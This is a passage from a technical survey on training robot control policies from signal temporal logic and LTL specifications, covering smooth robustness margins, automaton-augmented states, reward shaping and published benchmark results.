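At k = 1 the robot learns from all four steps, but the reported margin is far too low. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) proves that the smooth minimum of m numbers is never above the true minimum and is at most log(m)/k below it. The error is largest when all the numbers are equal. If a robot keeps a clearance of exactly 0.6 metres for 100 steps, the true margin is 0.1, but at k = 10 the smooth version gives −0.36. Training would then push the robot further from a bomb that it was already avoiding. This error is on the safe side, but it could make the robot take a longer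 route.

The matching smooth maximum for "eventually", (1/k) log Σ exp(k · margin), has the opposite error. Suppose the robot approaches the goal and then waits 0.1 metres outside it, giving margins of −0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The true margin is −0.1, because the robot never enters the goal. At k = 10 the smooth maximum is +0.01, which wrongly indicates success, because the formula adds up the contributions of the three near misses.

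Gilpin and colleagues describe an earlier alternative based on arithmetic and geometric means. With this method, a positive score always means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. However, its gradient is undefined at some points, so gradient methods cannot guarantee that they will reach even a local maximum. Their own solution keeps the smooth minimum and replaces the maximum with a weighted average:

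Σ margin · exp(k · margin) / Σ exp(k · margin)

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a positive score again guarantees satisfaction. For the robot waiting outside the goal, the weighted average is −0.10 at k = 10. The guarantee requires that "not" applies only to basic statements, because negating an underestimate turns it into an overestimate. Developers can rewrite any STL formula in this form without making it much longer. It follows from the gradient formula that a step far from the goal can get a small gradient that pushes it further away, because moving away reduces the weight of its low margin in the average.

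Work on neural policies has often kept the log-sum-exp formulas and chosen a large k. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) uses k = 500, so the smooth maximum over 25 steps overstates the margin by less than 0.007. On the paper's driving task, the trained controller satisfied the rules in 54.2% of validation cases with k = 1, 94.6% with k = 10, and about 95.7% with values from 100 to 10,000. A very sharp minimum did no harm there, although it sends nearly all the gradient to one step. Each training batch contained many trajectories with different worst steps, which may have helped. Developers who train with a smoothed margin can still judge the finished policy by the exact one, as Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*.

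### From the margin to the network's weights

The gradient of the margin with respect to the trajectory shows which positions should change, but a policy chooses actions. The link between the two is the dynamics function f, which gives the next state from the current state and action:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Suppose the robot moves directly away from the bomb and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. Each clearance is the previous one plus 0.2 times the chosen speed. The third clearance therefore depends on the first two speeds, with a slope of 0.2 for each, and raising both by 0.5 metres per second would add the missing 0.2 metres. Backpropagation computes these slopes and uses them to work out how the third clearance changes with the network's weights. The same weights produced both speeds, so the training code adds the two contributions.

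When a policy reacts to its observations, changing one speed also changes later observations and therefore later actions. Full backpropagation through time includes these effects. Zheng and colleagues leave them out by treating the recorded observations as fixed. This makes their gradient approximate, but they don't have to differentiate the simulator repeatedly.

All of this requires a differentiable model of the dynamics, such as the equation of motion in the driving experiments. Contact and sudden switches are harder to model this way. A foot, for example, is either on the ground or off it. In Meng and Fan's work, a robot's battery timer resets when the robot reaches a charger. They blend the "reset" and "no reset" versions of the next state, with weights that change smoothly as the robot approaches the switching point. Zheng and colleagues use a simulator with soft contacts, where the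 force builds up gradually instead of appearing at once.

Long trajectories can make training difficult even when the model is exact. To find how an early action affects a late state, backpropagation multiplies the sensitivities of all the steps in between. If each step passes on 90% of a change, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps, so the early actions get practically no gradient. If each step magnifies the change by 10%, it grows almost 14,000 times, which makes training unstable. The clearance robot has neither problem, since an extra metre at one step is still an extra metre 100 steps later.

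Planning a path first can avoid differentiating the robot's dynamics. *Co-learning Planning and Control Policies Constrained by Differentiable Logic Specifications* (Xiong, Lawson and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to propose waypoints and computes the STL margin on them. A separate controller learns to follow the waypoints by ordinary reinforcement learning. A path could satisfy the formula but contain sharp turns that a four-legged robot can't make, so the planner also gets a reward for paths that the controller completes quickly.

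Xiong and colleagues contrast this with the older practice of using the margin as a reward. A reward of −0.2 indicates only that the whole path was poor, so a reinforcement learner has to compare many paths to find out why. Backpropagating the margin shows which waypoint to move and in which direction. STLnet's teacher gives more specific feedback by supplying corrected values, but it doesn't account for whether a robot could produce them.

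### Why the policy needs memory

Training on the margin doesn't by itself give a policy the memory it needs for a task such as "red, then green". A network that sees only the current state has to choose the same action for any two histories that end in that state.

A policy needs a clock to follow rules with time windows. The rule "stay at A from second 5 to second 10" becomes "stay at A from second 4 to second 9" one second later, and a policy that keeps applying the original version will postpone going to A forever. Meng and Fan (2023) add a timer to the state and rewrite the rule as "whenever the timer is between 5 and 10, be at A". Their policy can then be an ordinary network without memory.

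Another option is a recurrent network, which reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a summary of it. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) trains one with a loss that adds a penalty for control effort to the negative of the average margin. Recurrent networks suit formulas that depend on the trajectory's history in complicated ways, but the developer can't easily check what the summary contains.

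*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses reinforcement learning and adds flags to the state that record which subgoals the agent has reached and which rules it has broken. On ten tasks with simple dynamics, a version with a clock and flags succeeded in 84.6% of cases. Removing the flags but keeping the same reward lowered the success rate to 47.5%, and removing the clock as well lowered it to 11.4%.

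### A few demonstrations as a guide

An early example of training on the margin shows how easily it can settle on a poor solution. Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a controller for a simulated car. The car had to slow down inside one region for eight half-second steps, then stop in a goal region, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The first region and the obstacle moved from one episode to the next. The controller was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which also received an encoded image of the layout. Their loss was

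L = average of LeakyReLU(−margin) + γ · (difference from demonstrations)

LeakyReLU is applied to the negated margin. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so a margin of −0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss, while a margin of 1.5 subtracts only 0.015. This keeps training focused on violations instead of making safe trajectories safer. The second part of the loss compares the controller's states and actions with 32 demonstrations, which a person recorded with a game controller.

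Without the demonstrations (γ = 0), the car learned to pass the obstacle only on the right, so it missed the first region when that region was on the left. Small changes to the path could not fix this, because shifting it gradually from one side to the other would take it through the obstacle. With the demonstrations, the car learned to use both sides, and γ = 1.4 gave the highest average margin. The demonstrations improved satisfaction of the formula even though their part of the loss doesn't include the formula. Earlier recurrent controllers had needed a large set of satisfying trajectories, each computed in advance by solving an optimisation problem.

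Leung and Pavone also searched repeatedly for starting positions and layouts where the controller failed, and added them to the training set. They then ran 100 trials with random disturbances:

| Controller | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| Network plans all actions at the start | 48% |
| Network reacts to the trajectory so far | 91% |
| Optimiser replans when it predicts a violation | 93% |
| Reacting network, adjusted during the run | 100% |

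The last controller computes the same margin gradient while the car is driving. If it predicts a violation, it takes up to three gradient steps on the network's final layers (one step also reached 100%). The controllers at 48% and 91% use the same trained network, so the gap between them comes entirely from reacting to disturbances. The optimiser was almost as successful as the reacting network, but about a tenth of its steps took at least a second to compute, which is too slow for a moving car.

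### Neural predictive control

Meng and Fan's 2023 controller needs no demonstrations. A small network receives the current state and predicts the next 10 to 25 actions. A model of the dynamics turns these actions into a trajectory, and the loss is max(0, γ − margin), the same capped form that Ye and colleagues later used for their factory vehicle. At run time, the agent carries out the first action and predicts again from the new state. Training takes hours, but the trained network is 10 to 100 times faster than methods that solve an optimisation problem at every step.

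The cap γ has to be above zero. With γ = 0, training stops improving a trajectory once it barely satisfies the formula, and the network satisfied the driving rules in 78.8% of validation cases. The rate rose to 91.2% with γ = 0.1 and to about 96% with γ between 0.5 and 1.0. Training on 800 starting states instead of 50,000 lowered the rate from 95.7% to 83.6%.

The six tasks included driving through junctions, steering a ship and moving a robot arm. Compared with the best baseline other than the cross-entropy method, the network did 20% better on keeping a ship near the centre of a river, 45% better on navigation with a limited battery and 8% better on the arm, but about 3% worse on the three simpler tasks. The cross-entropy method, which needs no gradient, repeatedly samples candidates and keeps the best. It did slightly better than the network on three tasks and much worse on the other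 three, so having a gradient was not an advantage on every task.

These percentages are a more lenient measure than the satisfaction rate of whole episodes. Meng and Fan checked a short segment from every time step and calculated the fraction that satisfied the formula, so an agent can score well and still crash. In the river task, they moved one obstacle and enlarged another so that the layout differed from the training data. The network still scored 54%, but its safety rate was only 6% because most ships hit the first obstacle. A backup planner, which samples other actions when the network's plan breaks a rule, raised the score to 85% and the safety rate to 100%.

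### Direct gradients compared with reinforcement learning

In 2025, Meng and colleagues compared a direct-gradient method with several reinforcement learners. Their own method, TGPO, splits a formula into subgoals and constraints and proposes a time for reaching each subgoal. An ordinary reinforcement learner then gets frequent rewards for approaching the next subgoal on schedule. The direct-gradient baseline rolls out a policy through the simulator and backpropagates the smoothed margin. They used five environments with ten STL tasks each and trained every method with seven random seeds.

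The baseline did well on a robot arm, where each joint angle follows the chosen joint speed. It did much worse on a quadcopter with full nonlinear dynamics, and failed completely on a four-legged "ant". Meng and colleagues suspect that the ant simulator's approximate gradients did not match the real effect of its contacts. The enhanced version of TGPO succeeded in 86.5% of quadcopter cases and 61.6% of ant cases.

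Missing memory could also explain part of the gap. The direct-gradient policy received the current state and possibly the time, but not TGPO's flags for completed subgoals. Removing those flags from TGPO lowered its success rate by 37 percentage points on the simple dynamics. The comparison is between two complete methods, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from using gradients.

In a further test with up to 1,000 steps, longer episodes didn't hurt the direct-gradient method, but the other reinforcement learners got much worse. However, this test avoided much of the usual difficulty with long horizons because it used a point that moves at whatever velocity the policy chooses. As with the clearance robot, a change in the point's position carries over from step to step without shrinking or growing.

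TGPO with its clock and flags performed poorly when its only reward was the final margin, succeeding in 11.7% of cases. Adding a penalty for broken constraints raised the success rate to 46.9%, and adding a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal raised it to 84.6%.

### Training a population of policies

In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a direct-gradient method that trains 64 policies together. It builds on *STL-SVPIO* (2026), which optimises a sequence of actions for one starting position instead of a policy. The method updates each policy in the direction that would raise its own margin, and also applies improvements from policies that behave similarly. It pushes similar policies apart so that the population doesn't settle on one solution, a problem that Leung and Pavone solved with demonstrations. On a task with two valid routes, all six training runs ended with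 some policies on each route.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter and a robot arm in simulation. They also trained a single policy, which is essentially plain gradient descent on the margin, and three reinforcement learners with detailed rewards that they wrote with the help of a coding model. The table shows average success rates over six training runs, each with 1,000 test episodes:

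| Task | 64 policies | One policy | Best reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: visit regions in order, on time | 87.7% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Quadcopter: avoid, then enter, a signalled region | 71.9% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Quadcopter: hit a ball into a target | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Quadcopter: remove two of five pillars | 5.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Arm: avoid, then enter, a signalled region | 99.98% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
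| Arm: hit a ball into a target | 35.8% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Plain gradient descent was enough for the tasks that mainly involve reaching one region in time. It never succeeded on the first task, where the quadcopter must wait in one region, enter a second within two seconds and then fly home. The population reached a success rate of 87.7% on that task but used 64 times as much simulation as the single policy. Zheng and colleagues do not report a comparison with 64 independently trained policies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the exchange between policies and how much from having more attempts.

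Another comparison supports the margin itself. When the same population trained on the gradient of the detailed reward instead, success on the first task fell from 87.7% to 45.2%, and the quadcopter never hit the ball into the target. The difference was small on the signalled-region task (71.9% against 66.1%). More work might improve the detailed reward, but the margin only required writing the formula and its basic statements.

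Zheng and colleagues retrained two of the quadcopter policies for a real drone and ran 60 trials of each. The drone completed the signalled-region task 37 times. In the ball task, it touched the ball in a third of the trials and sent it into the target twice, crashing after one of those hits. In simulation, the policy for this harder set-up had succeeded in only 0.78% of episodes, so most of the difficulty was already present there.

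## Feeding the automaton's state to the policy

The flags that Meng and colleagues added to TGPO record which subgoals the agent has reached. An automaton can keep the same kind of record for any LTLf formula. The second main training method gives the policy the automaton's current state as an extra input. The policy usually learns from rewards, so the automaton doesn't have to provide a gradient and an ordinary DFA is enough.

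### Why the current cell is not enough

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a five-cell corridor with a red cell at the left end and a green cell at the right end. It has to visit red and then green, which is the formula F(red ∧ X F(green)). The agent must move left from the middle cell on the way to red and right from the same cell on the way to green.

A policy that sees only the current cell and always makes the same move there can't do both. If it moves left from the middle, it never reaches green, and if it moves right, it never reaches red. A policy that flips a coin at each of the three inner cells and turns back at the ends does eventually finish, but it takes 28 steps on average, compared with 6 for the direct route.

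The automaton for this formula has three states: u₀ (red pending), u₁ (green pending) and u₂ (done). A policy that also takes this state as input can move left in u₀ and right in u₁. It doesn't need the rest of the history, because any two histories that end in the same automaton state leave the same task remaining.

### The product of environment and automaton

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward must depend on the present in the same way, and a reward for "red, then green" does not. The product construction fixes this by treating the environment's state s and the automaton's state q as a single state (s, q). If L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition function, the probability of each next pair is

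P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the corridor is slippery, so that a move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent is next to the red cell, the automaton is in u₀, and the policy moves left. With probability 0.9, the agent enters the red cell, the labelling function outputs *red*, and the automaton moves to u₁, so the new pair is (red cell, u₁). With probability 0.1, nothing changes. The pair (red cell, u₀) has probability zero, because the automaton leaves u₀ as soon as the agent enters the red cell.

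Under this definition, the automaton reads only the cells that the agent enters, so it never reads the starting cell. If an agent can start on a red cell, the code should feed that cell to the automaton before the first move.

The corridor's product has 15 states (five cells times three automaton states), but training code doesn't need to list them. It stores the automaton's current state, updates it after every step, and passes it to the network, for example as a list of zeros with a single 1. A developer can also train a separate policy or output layer for each automaton state.

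Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *LTL2Action* that the best policy that sees only the product state achieves the same expected return as the best policy that sees the full history. Their version stores the unfinished part of the formula instead of an automaton state, which serves the same purpose. A recurrent network could learn to remember the visit to red by itself, but it would have to infer from the rewards what is worth remembering.

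### Turning acceptance into a reward

A reward can now depend on the automaton's state. Vaezipoor and colleagues give +1 when the trace has permanently satisfied the formula, −1 when it has permanently violated it, and 0 at every other step. The episode ends at the first non-zero reward. This scheme can make a half-trained policy too cautious. If its attempts satisfy the formula 40% of the time and violate it 60% of the time, their average reward is −0.2, so the policy would get a higher reward by standing still until time runs out.

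Reward machines, introduced in 2018, generalise this idea. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward, so a designer can reward intermediate steps as well as the final one. Because the machine's transitions are known, the training code can reuse each real step for every automaton state. For example, after a step onto the red cell in u₁, the code can also work out what would have happened in u₀.

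For tasks that never end, the usual reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state of a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Because reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, this reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a safe patrol visits an accepting state every 10 steps, while a shortcut visits one every 2 steps but has a 1% chance of permanent failure each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe patrol has a return of 0.54 and the shortcut has a return of 4.05, even though the shortcut is certain to fail eventually. With a discount factor of 0.999, the safe patrol has the higher return, 99 compared with 82. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) write in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that correcting this bias takes a slightly more sophisticated objective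 than discounted visits.

Acceptance rewards are also sparse. If random exploration completes each of three subgoals one time in ten, only one episode in a thousand earns the reward. A bonus for every advance in the automaton gives earlier feedback, but it can change which policy is best. If the automaton can return to an earlier state, the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly by undoing and redoing a step.

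Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, avoids this problem. The designer assigns a potential Φ to each product state, and the training code adds

γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0.5 in u₁ and zero in the other two states. Reaching red then earns 0.45 immediately. Each step towards green costs 0.05, and the last one costs 0.5 on top of earning the real reward of 1. After discounting, the added amounts sum to exactly zero however long the walk takes, so the best policy stays the same.

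If time ran out in u₁, the agent would keep part of the bonus without finishing the task, so Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, set the potential to zero whenever an episode terminates. They also point out that a potential based only on the automaton's state doesn't change between subgoals, so it rewards the agent for reaching red but doesn't help it find red.

### Goals and safety in Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

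Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL), get more out of the automaton than its current state. Their program looks at the transitions that leave each state. Those that lead to a failing state show what the agent must avoid for now, and the others show which goals would make progress. For the task "reach A or B without entering the danger zone, then reach C", it finds:

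| Automaton state | Safety condition | Current goals |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | stay out of the danger zone | A or B |
| q₁ | none | C |
| q₂ (accepting) | none | C |

The danger-zone rule stops applying once the agent reaches A or B, whereas ordinary safe reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed constraint. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step near the final goal, C, so the accepting state keeps C as its goal to make the agent stay there.

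ACQL builds on Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future discounted reward of each action. ACQL's network also receives the position of the current goal, which lets it learn from failed episodes through a technique called hindsight experience replay. Suppose the agent sets out for a goal at (5, 5) but ends up at (2, 3) and receives no reward. The training code replaces the goal with (2, 3) throughout the recorded episode and changes the reward to 1 at the steps near that point, which turns the episode into a successful example of reaching (2, 3). Manganaris and colleagues found that they also had to place the goals randomly in each training episode to keep training stable.

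ACQL takes the lower of the two predicted values if the automaton requires two goals at once, and the higher one if either goal will do. The predictions don't account for later goals, which Manganaris and colleagues list as a limitation.

ACQL uses a second network to predict the worst future satisfaction margin of the current safety conditions. Most constrained reinforcement learning instead keeps the sum of expected future costs below a limit that the developer has to choose. ACQL's policy considers only actions whose predicted margin is above zero, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If no action qualifies, it picks the safest. During training, it also takes a random action 10% of the time, regardless of either network's predictions, so it can violate the safety conditions while it is learning.

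The safety network learns from the target

y = γ_c · min(c, next value) + (1 − γ_c) · c

where c is the current margin and γ_c is a separate discount factor for safety. Suppose the margins over four steps are 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5. The value at the first step should be −0.2. With γ_c at 0.8, its value at the start of training, the formula gives 0.008, so the first step wrongly counts as safe. With γ_c at 0.98, it gives −0.18.

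Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy if γ_c approaches 1 and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Their experiments use neural networks and cap γ_c at 0.98, so the proof doesn't cover them. The cap also limits how early the network can detect a coming violation. If the margin is 0.6 until it suddenly falls to −0.2, the value turns negative only 14 steps before the violation, which is enough if the agent can still change course.

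The constraint itself also allows some violations, because it applies to the average of each episode's worst margin. If the worst margin is 0.5 in half of a policy's episodes and −0.2 in the other half, the average is 0.15, and the policy counts as safe even though it breaks the rule half the time. This matters when the environment or the policy is random.

### How well ACQL worked

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on five tasks with three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The obstacles existed only in the formula, so the robots could pass through them. Each robot chose among a few directions of movement. For the ant, each direction was a walking policy trained in advance, so ACQL did not have to learn to coordinate the legs.

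There were two baselines. One was a reward machine with shaped rewards, which ended the episode when the agent broke a rule. The other was the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step, and then plans which one to use. Each method had 5 million training steps, or 5 million per subgoal for the options framework. The table shows satisfaction rates in percent for ACQL, the options framework and the reward machine, in that order, averaged over five training runs:

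| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 83.8 / 98.8 / 0 | 100 / 98.8 / 0 | 98.8 / 91.2 / 1.2 |
| A and B in either order | 98.8 / 100 / 61.3 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 0 | 98.8 / 76.2 / 2.5 |
| A, always avoiding a region | 100 / 0 / 3.8 | 95.0 / 15.0 / 2.5 | 85.0 / 8.8 / 3.8 |
| Avoid a region until A, then B | 60.0 / 0 / 2.5 | 97.5 / 0 / 0 | 87.5 / 0 / 0 |
| Keep looping between A and B, always avoiding a region | 62.5 / 0 / 0 | 82.5 / 0 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 / 0 |

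For the last task, a run counted as successful if the robot completed at least one loop and was never unsafe. The options framework did as well as ACQL on most tasks without an obstacle, and better on two of them, but nearly always failed when there was something to avoid. ACQL's overall success rate is therefore higher mostly because it is safer than this baseline.

The 60.0% for the point mass is an average over five training runs with very different results. Manganaris and colleagues report a standard deviation of 54.8, which is what three perfect runs and two complete failures would give. All five runs used the same automaton and reward, so anyone using the method should train several policies and test each one.

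Both of ACQL's additions were essential in these tests. Without relabelling, average success on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the worst-moment safety value with a sum of costs lowered success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. In the paper's main results, ACQL averages 87.5% rather than 75.4% on what should be the same safety tasks. The paper does not explain this difference, but it is small compared with the drop caused by replacing the safety value.

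Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then ran on a real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the paper gives no success rate for the real arm.

### One policy for many formulas

ACQL trains a policy for a single formula, so a new formula requires more training. To follow new formulas without retraining, a policy needs a description of the remaining task. The automaton's state number isn't enough, because state 1 might mean "green pending" in one automaton and "danger zone entered" in another.

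The description of the automaton's state given to the policy has to include more than the next goal. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example of two rooms that each contain a blue square. One room also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". A policy that receives only the instruction "go to blue" has no information about which room to enter, so it succeeds half of the time.

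LTL2Action gives the policy the formula itself and rewrites it as the agent makes progress. At each step, F(φ) becomes "whatever remains of φ after this step, or F(φ)". When the agent reaches red, F(red ∧ X F(green)) becomes F(green) ∨ F(red ∧ X F(green)). The second part can be true only if the first is, so a logic program simplifies the formula to F(green). Winkler and colleagues' second monitor uses the same kind of rewriting, which avoids building the automaton in advance.

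A graph network then turns the formula into a list of numbers. Each operator and proposition is a node, and information passes from the propositions up to the main operator, whose final numbers represent the whole formula. A policy network receives these numbers together with an encoding of the agent's observation. Each training episode uses a new random formula. To save time, Vaezipoor and colleagues first train the graph network in an environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true. This lets the network learn what formulas mean without also learning to move.

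Their main test was a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two cells. One family of tasks, with more than 970 million possible formulas, required visiting letters in a given order while avoiding others. The table shows the average total reward (success rate minus violation rate) on this family. The longer sequences had up to six stages instead of three, and the tasks in the last column had up to three sequences at once instead of two.

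| What the policy receives | Same size as in training | Longer sequences | More sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining formula, graph network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Remaining formula, recurrent network | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Which propositions would help or harm now | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Original formula, recurrent network with its own memory | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

The bottom row shows how much harder it was for the policy to keep track of progress by itself. The graph network performed just as well on longer sequences, but did worse with three sequences at once. A score of 0.64 means it succeeded in at most 82% of episodes.

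Planning ahead matters most for success when a wrong choice can't be undone. On a second family, which had ordering rules but nothing to avoid, the policy that was given only the immediate effects of each proposition succeeded almost as often as the graph network. Its discounted return was lower (0.40 compared with 0.48), so the main difference was that it took longer.

### Encoding automata

A policy can also receive the automaton as a graph. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of DFAs that must all accept. Automata can express some rules that LTLf cannot, such as "toggle the light switch an even number of times". Keeping the automata separate also avoids the increase in size from combining them.

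The graph network passes information backwards along each automaton's transitions to its current state, then to a shared "and" node, producing a list of 32 numbers. After each step, the code updates the automata and removes any states that no longer matter.

The choice of training automata matters because there is no natural way to pick a "typical" DFA. Yalcinkaya and colleagues treat any path through an automaton as a series of small tasks, each to reach one state while avoiding wrong transitions. They generate random series of such tasks, then change some transitions at random to create branches and loops. Each training example has at most five automata with at most ten states each. As in LTL2Action, the graph network first trains in an environment with one state.

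In this simple environment, the trained network satisfied about 90% or more of the tasks in every class tested, including sets of ten automata. On the letter grid, policies that used the pretrained network satisfied more than 95% of tasks from the training distribution, while policies without pretraining barely learned. Freezing the pretrained network worked slightly better than continuing to train it and was about 20% faster.

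A policy trained on the grid only with sets of one-stage tasks still satisfied about 90% of tasks from the full distribution, which include many stages. The network had been pretrained on multi-stage automata, so the policy only had to learn how to move. On two families of formulas from the LTL2Action paper, the automaton method generalised about as well as LTL2Action policies trained specifically on those families.

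### Using the formulas attached to automaton states

Building an entire automaton can take too long when a user gives the agent a complicated new task. Abate and colleagues use a newer translation from LTL to automata in which each state comes with formulas that describe what remains to be done. Their method, SemLTL, builds only the states the agent visits. One formula tracks the rest of the task, as in LTL2Action. A second tracks goals the agent must achieve again and again, so the method also works for behaviour that never ends.

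SemLTL calculates features from these formulas instead of learning a graph network. One feature, "trueness", estimates how close a formula is to being satisfied. For example, the task "visit red, and eventually stay on yellow forever" has two temporal parts, both of which must be true. Only one of the four combinations of true and false satisfies it, so its trueness is 0.25. Visiting red leaves only the second part and raises the trueness to 0.5, while visiting yellow first leaves it at 0.25. The policy receives the change in trueness for each possible input, which shows that visiting red is useful now.

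This estimate can be wrong. "Visit red, and never visit red" is impossible but also has a trueness of 0.25. Trueness covers only the next step, so a second feature shows which propositions will matter after each possible next step. In a test with one-way conveyor belts, similar to the locking doors, SemLTL succeeded in only half of the episodes without this feature and learned the best policy with it.

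The formula "eventually stay on yellow forever" poses another difficulty because the automaton has to guess when the permanent stay begins. SemLTL lets the policy make this guess as an extra action. Training starts with simple formulas such as F(red) and moves on to harder ones as the policy improves.

Abate and colleagues compared SemLTL with LTL2Action and DeepLTL, a 2025 method that builds the whole automaton and searches it for the best sequence of subgoals. The table shows success rates on the letter grid, averaged over five training runs:

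| Test formulas | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4.1 |
| Sequences where the letters to avoid change | 233 | 57% | timed out | 99% | 5.4 |
| Sequences with one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12% | timed out | 91% | 6.8 |
| Reach a goal while responding to triggers | 300 | 74% | timed out | 100% | 2.8 |

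"Timed out" means DeepLTL did not produce its first action within ten minutes. On tasks that end, DeepLTL did at least as well as SemLTL whenever its search was feasible. In a continuous environment where a robot drives between coloured zones, DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of episodes in which the zones to avoid changed, compared with 93% for SemLTL. On tasks that never end, SemLTL visited accepting states more often on average in every task family that DeepLTL could handle, though most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

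For tasks that end, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same remaining formula, so the performance gap between them comes mainly from how they encode it. In its own paper, LTL2Action did much better on new formulas from the family it had trained on, so its weaker results here may also reflect a different mix of training formulas.

### Propositions with numbers in them

The policies described so far use a fixed list of propositions, such as 12 letters or eight colours. A robot arm that may have to move an object to any position would need a separate proposition for each one. PlatoLTL instead treats "the gripper is at (x, y, z)" as a single template with three numbers. A small network for each template encodes its numbers, and this encoding replaces an ordinary proposition's encoding in the task description. The rest of the design comes from StructLTL, which trains a policy on sequences of subgoals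 and things to avoid. For a new formula, StructLTL finds such a sequence by searching the automaton.

PlatoLTL also adds environment-dependent potential-based shaping to guide the agent between subgoals. For each template, the designer supplies a rough measure of closeness, such as the distance between the gripper and an object. This measure can be much less accurate than an STL margin, because the labelling function still decides whether the proposition is true. Training adjusts the scale of the measure as the agent gets closer to its goals.

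If the arm must hold a cube at a target position, a potential equal to the lower of the two closeness scores guides the gripper to a point between the cube and the target, where neither condition is met. PlatoLTL asks the designer to mark which conditions usually last once achieved. The arm can keep holding the cube while it moves, so the potential guides it to the cube first and then to the target.

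Cloete and colleagues trained each method ten times in four simulated environments and tested it on new formulas. PlatoLTL's encoding alone reached success rates of 94.9% to 99.7% with a four-legged robot moving between coloured zones, and 85.5% to 99.9% on a grid. Methods that divided the numbers into bins or added them to the observation generally did much worse.

With a robot arm that moved cubes, the encoding alone almost never succeeded. Adding the shaping raised success to between 75.7% and 97.1%, depending on the formula. Shaping also helped two drones that had to reach positions together, which succeeded 84.4% to 96.2% of the time. It made little difference in the first two environments, where agents could find the goals by exploring. It also requires a useful measure of closeness, which may be difficult for someone to supply for a proposition such as "the room is tidy".

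### What the automaton guarantees

If the labelling function reports the right propositions, the automaton's state is always correct, because the code looks up each transition in a table or rewrites the formula by fixed rules. There is no learned memory that could fail on an unusual episode. All the methods above assume that the propositions are right. If the labelling function misses the visit to red, the policy will keep looking for red.

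Giving the policy the correct automaton state doesn't guarantee that it will act on it. ACQL's two failed point-mass runs received the same information as the three successful ones. Even with correct tracking, SemLTL failed in 21% of episodes on its hardest finite tasks in the continuous environment. The automaton enters a failing state only after the agent has broken the rule, so tracking alone cannot prevent a violation.

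A developer can check whether a policy uses the automaton by keeping the observation fixed and changing only the automaton's state. In the corridor, a policy that moves left from the middle cell in both u₀ and u₁ has not learned to use the automaton.

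## Robustness to noisy data, wrong labels and changed conditions

In practice, recorded data contain errors, detectors miss hazards, conditions change after training, and people write formulas that don't match what they want. A logic loss term clearly helps a network learn from corrupted data if the formula is right, but it can make the policy worse if the formula or its propositions are wrong.

### Corrupted training data

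Mezini and colleagues tested their local and global losses on the real logs Sepsis, BPIC 2013 and BPIC 2020. In 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the training events, they replaced the recorded activity with a different one chosen at random. They then trained an LSTM and a transformer to complete sequences, using the local loss, the global loss or no logic loss, and ran each configuration 15 times. The table shows the LSTM's satisfaction rates on Sepsis, where the noise did the most damage. The logic weight is 0.25 for the global loss and 0.75 for the local loss.

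| Events altered | Training sequences that still satisfy the formula | No logic loss | Global loss | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.4% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 29.6% | 87.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 13.5% | 75.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 58.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% |

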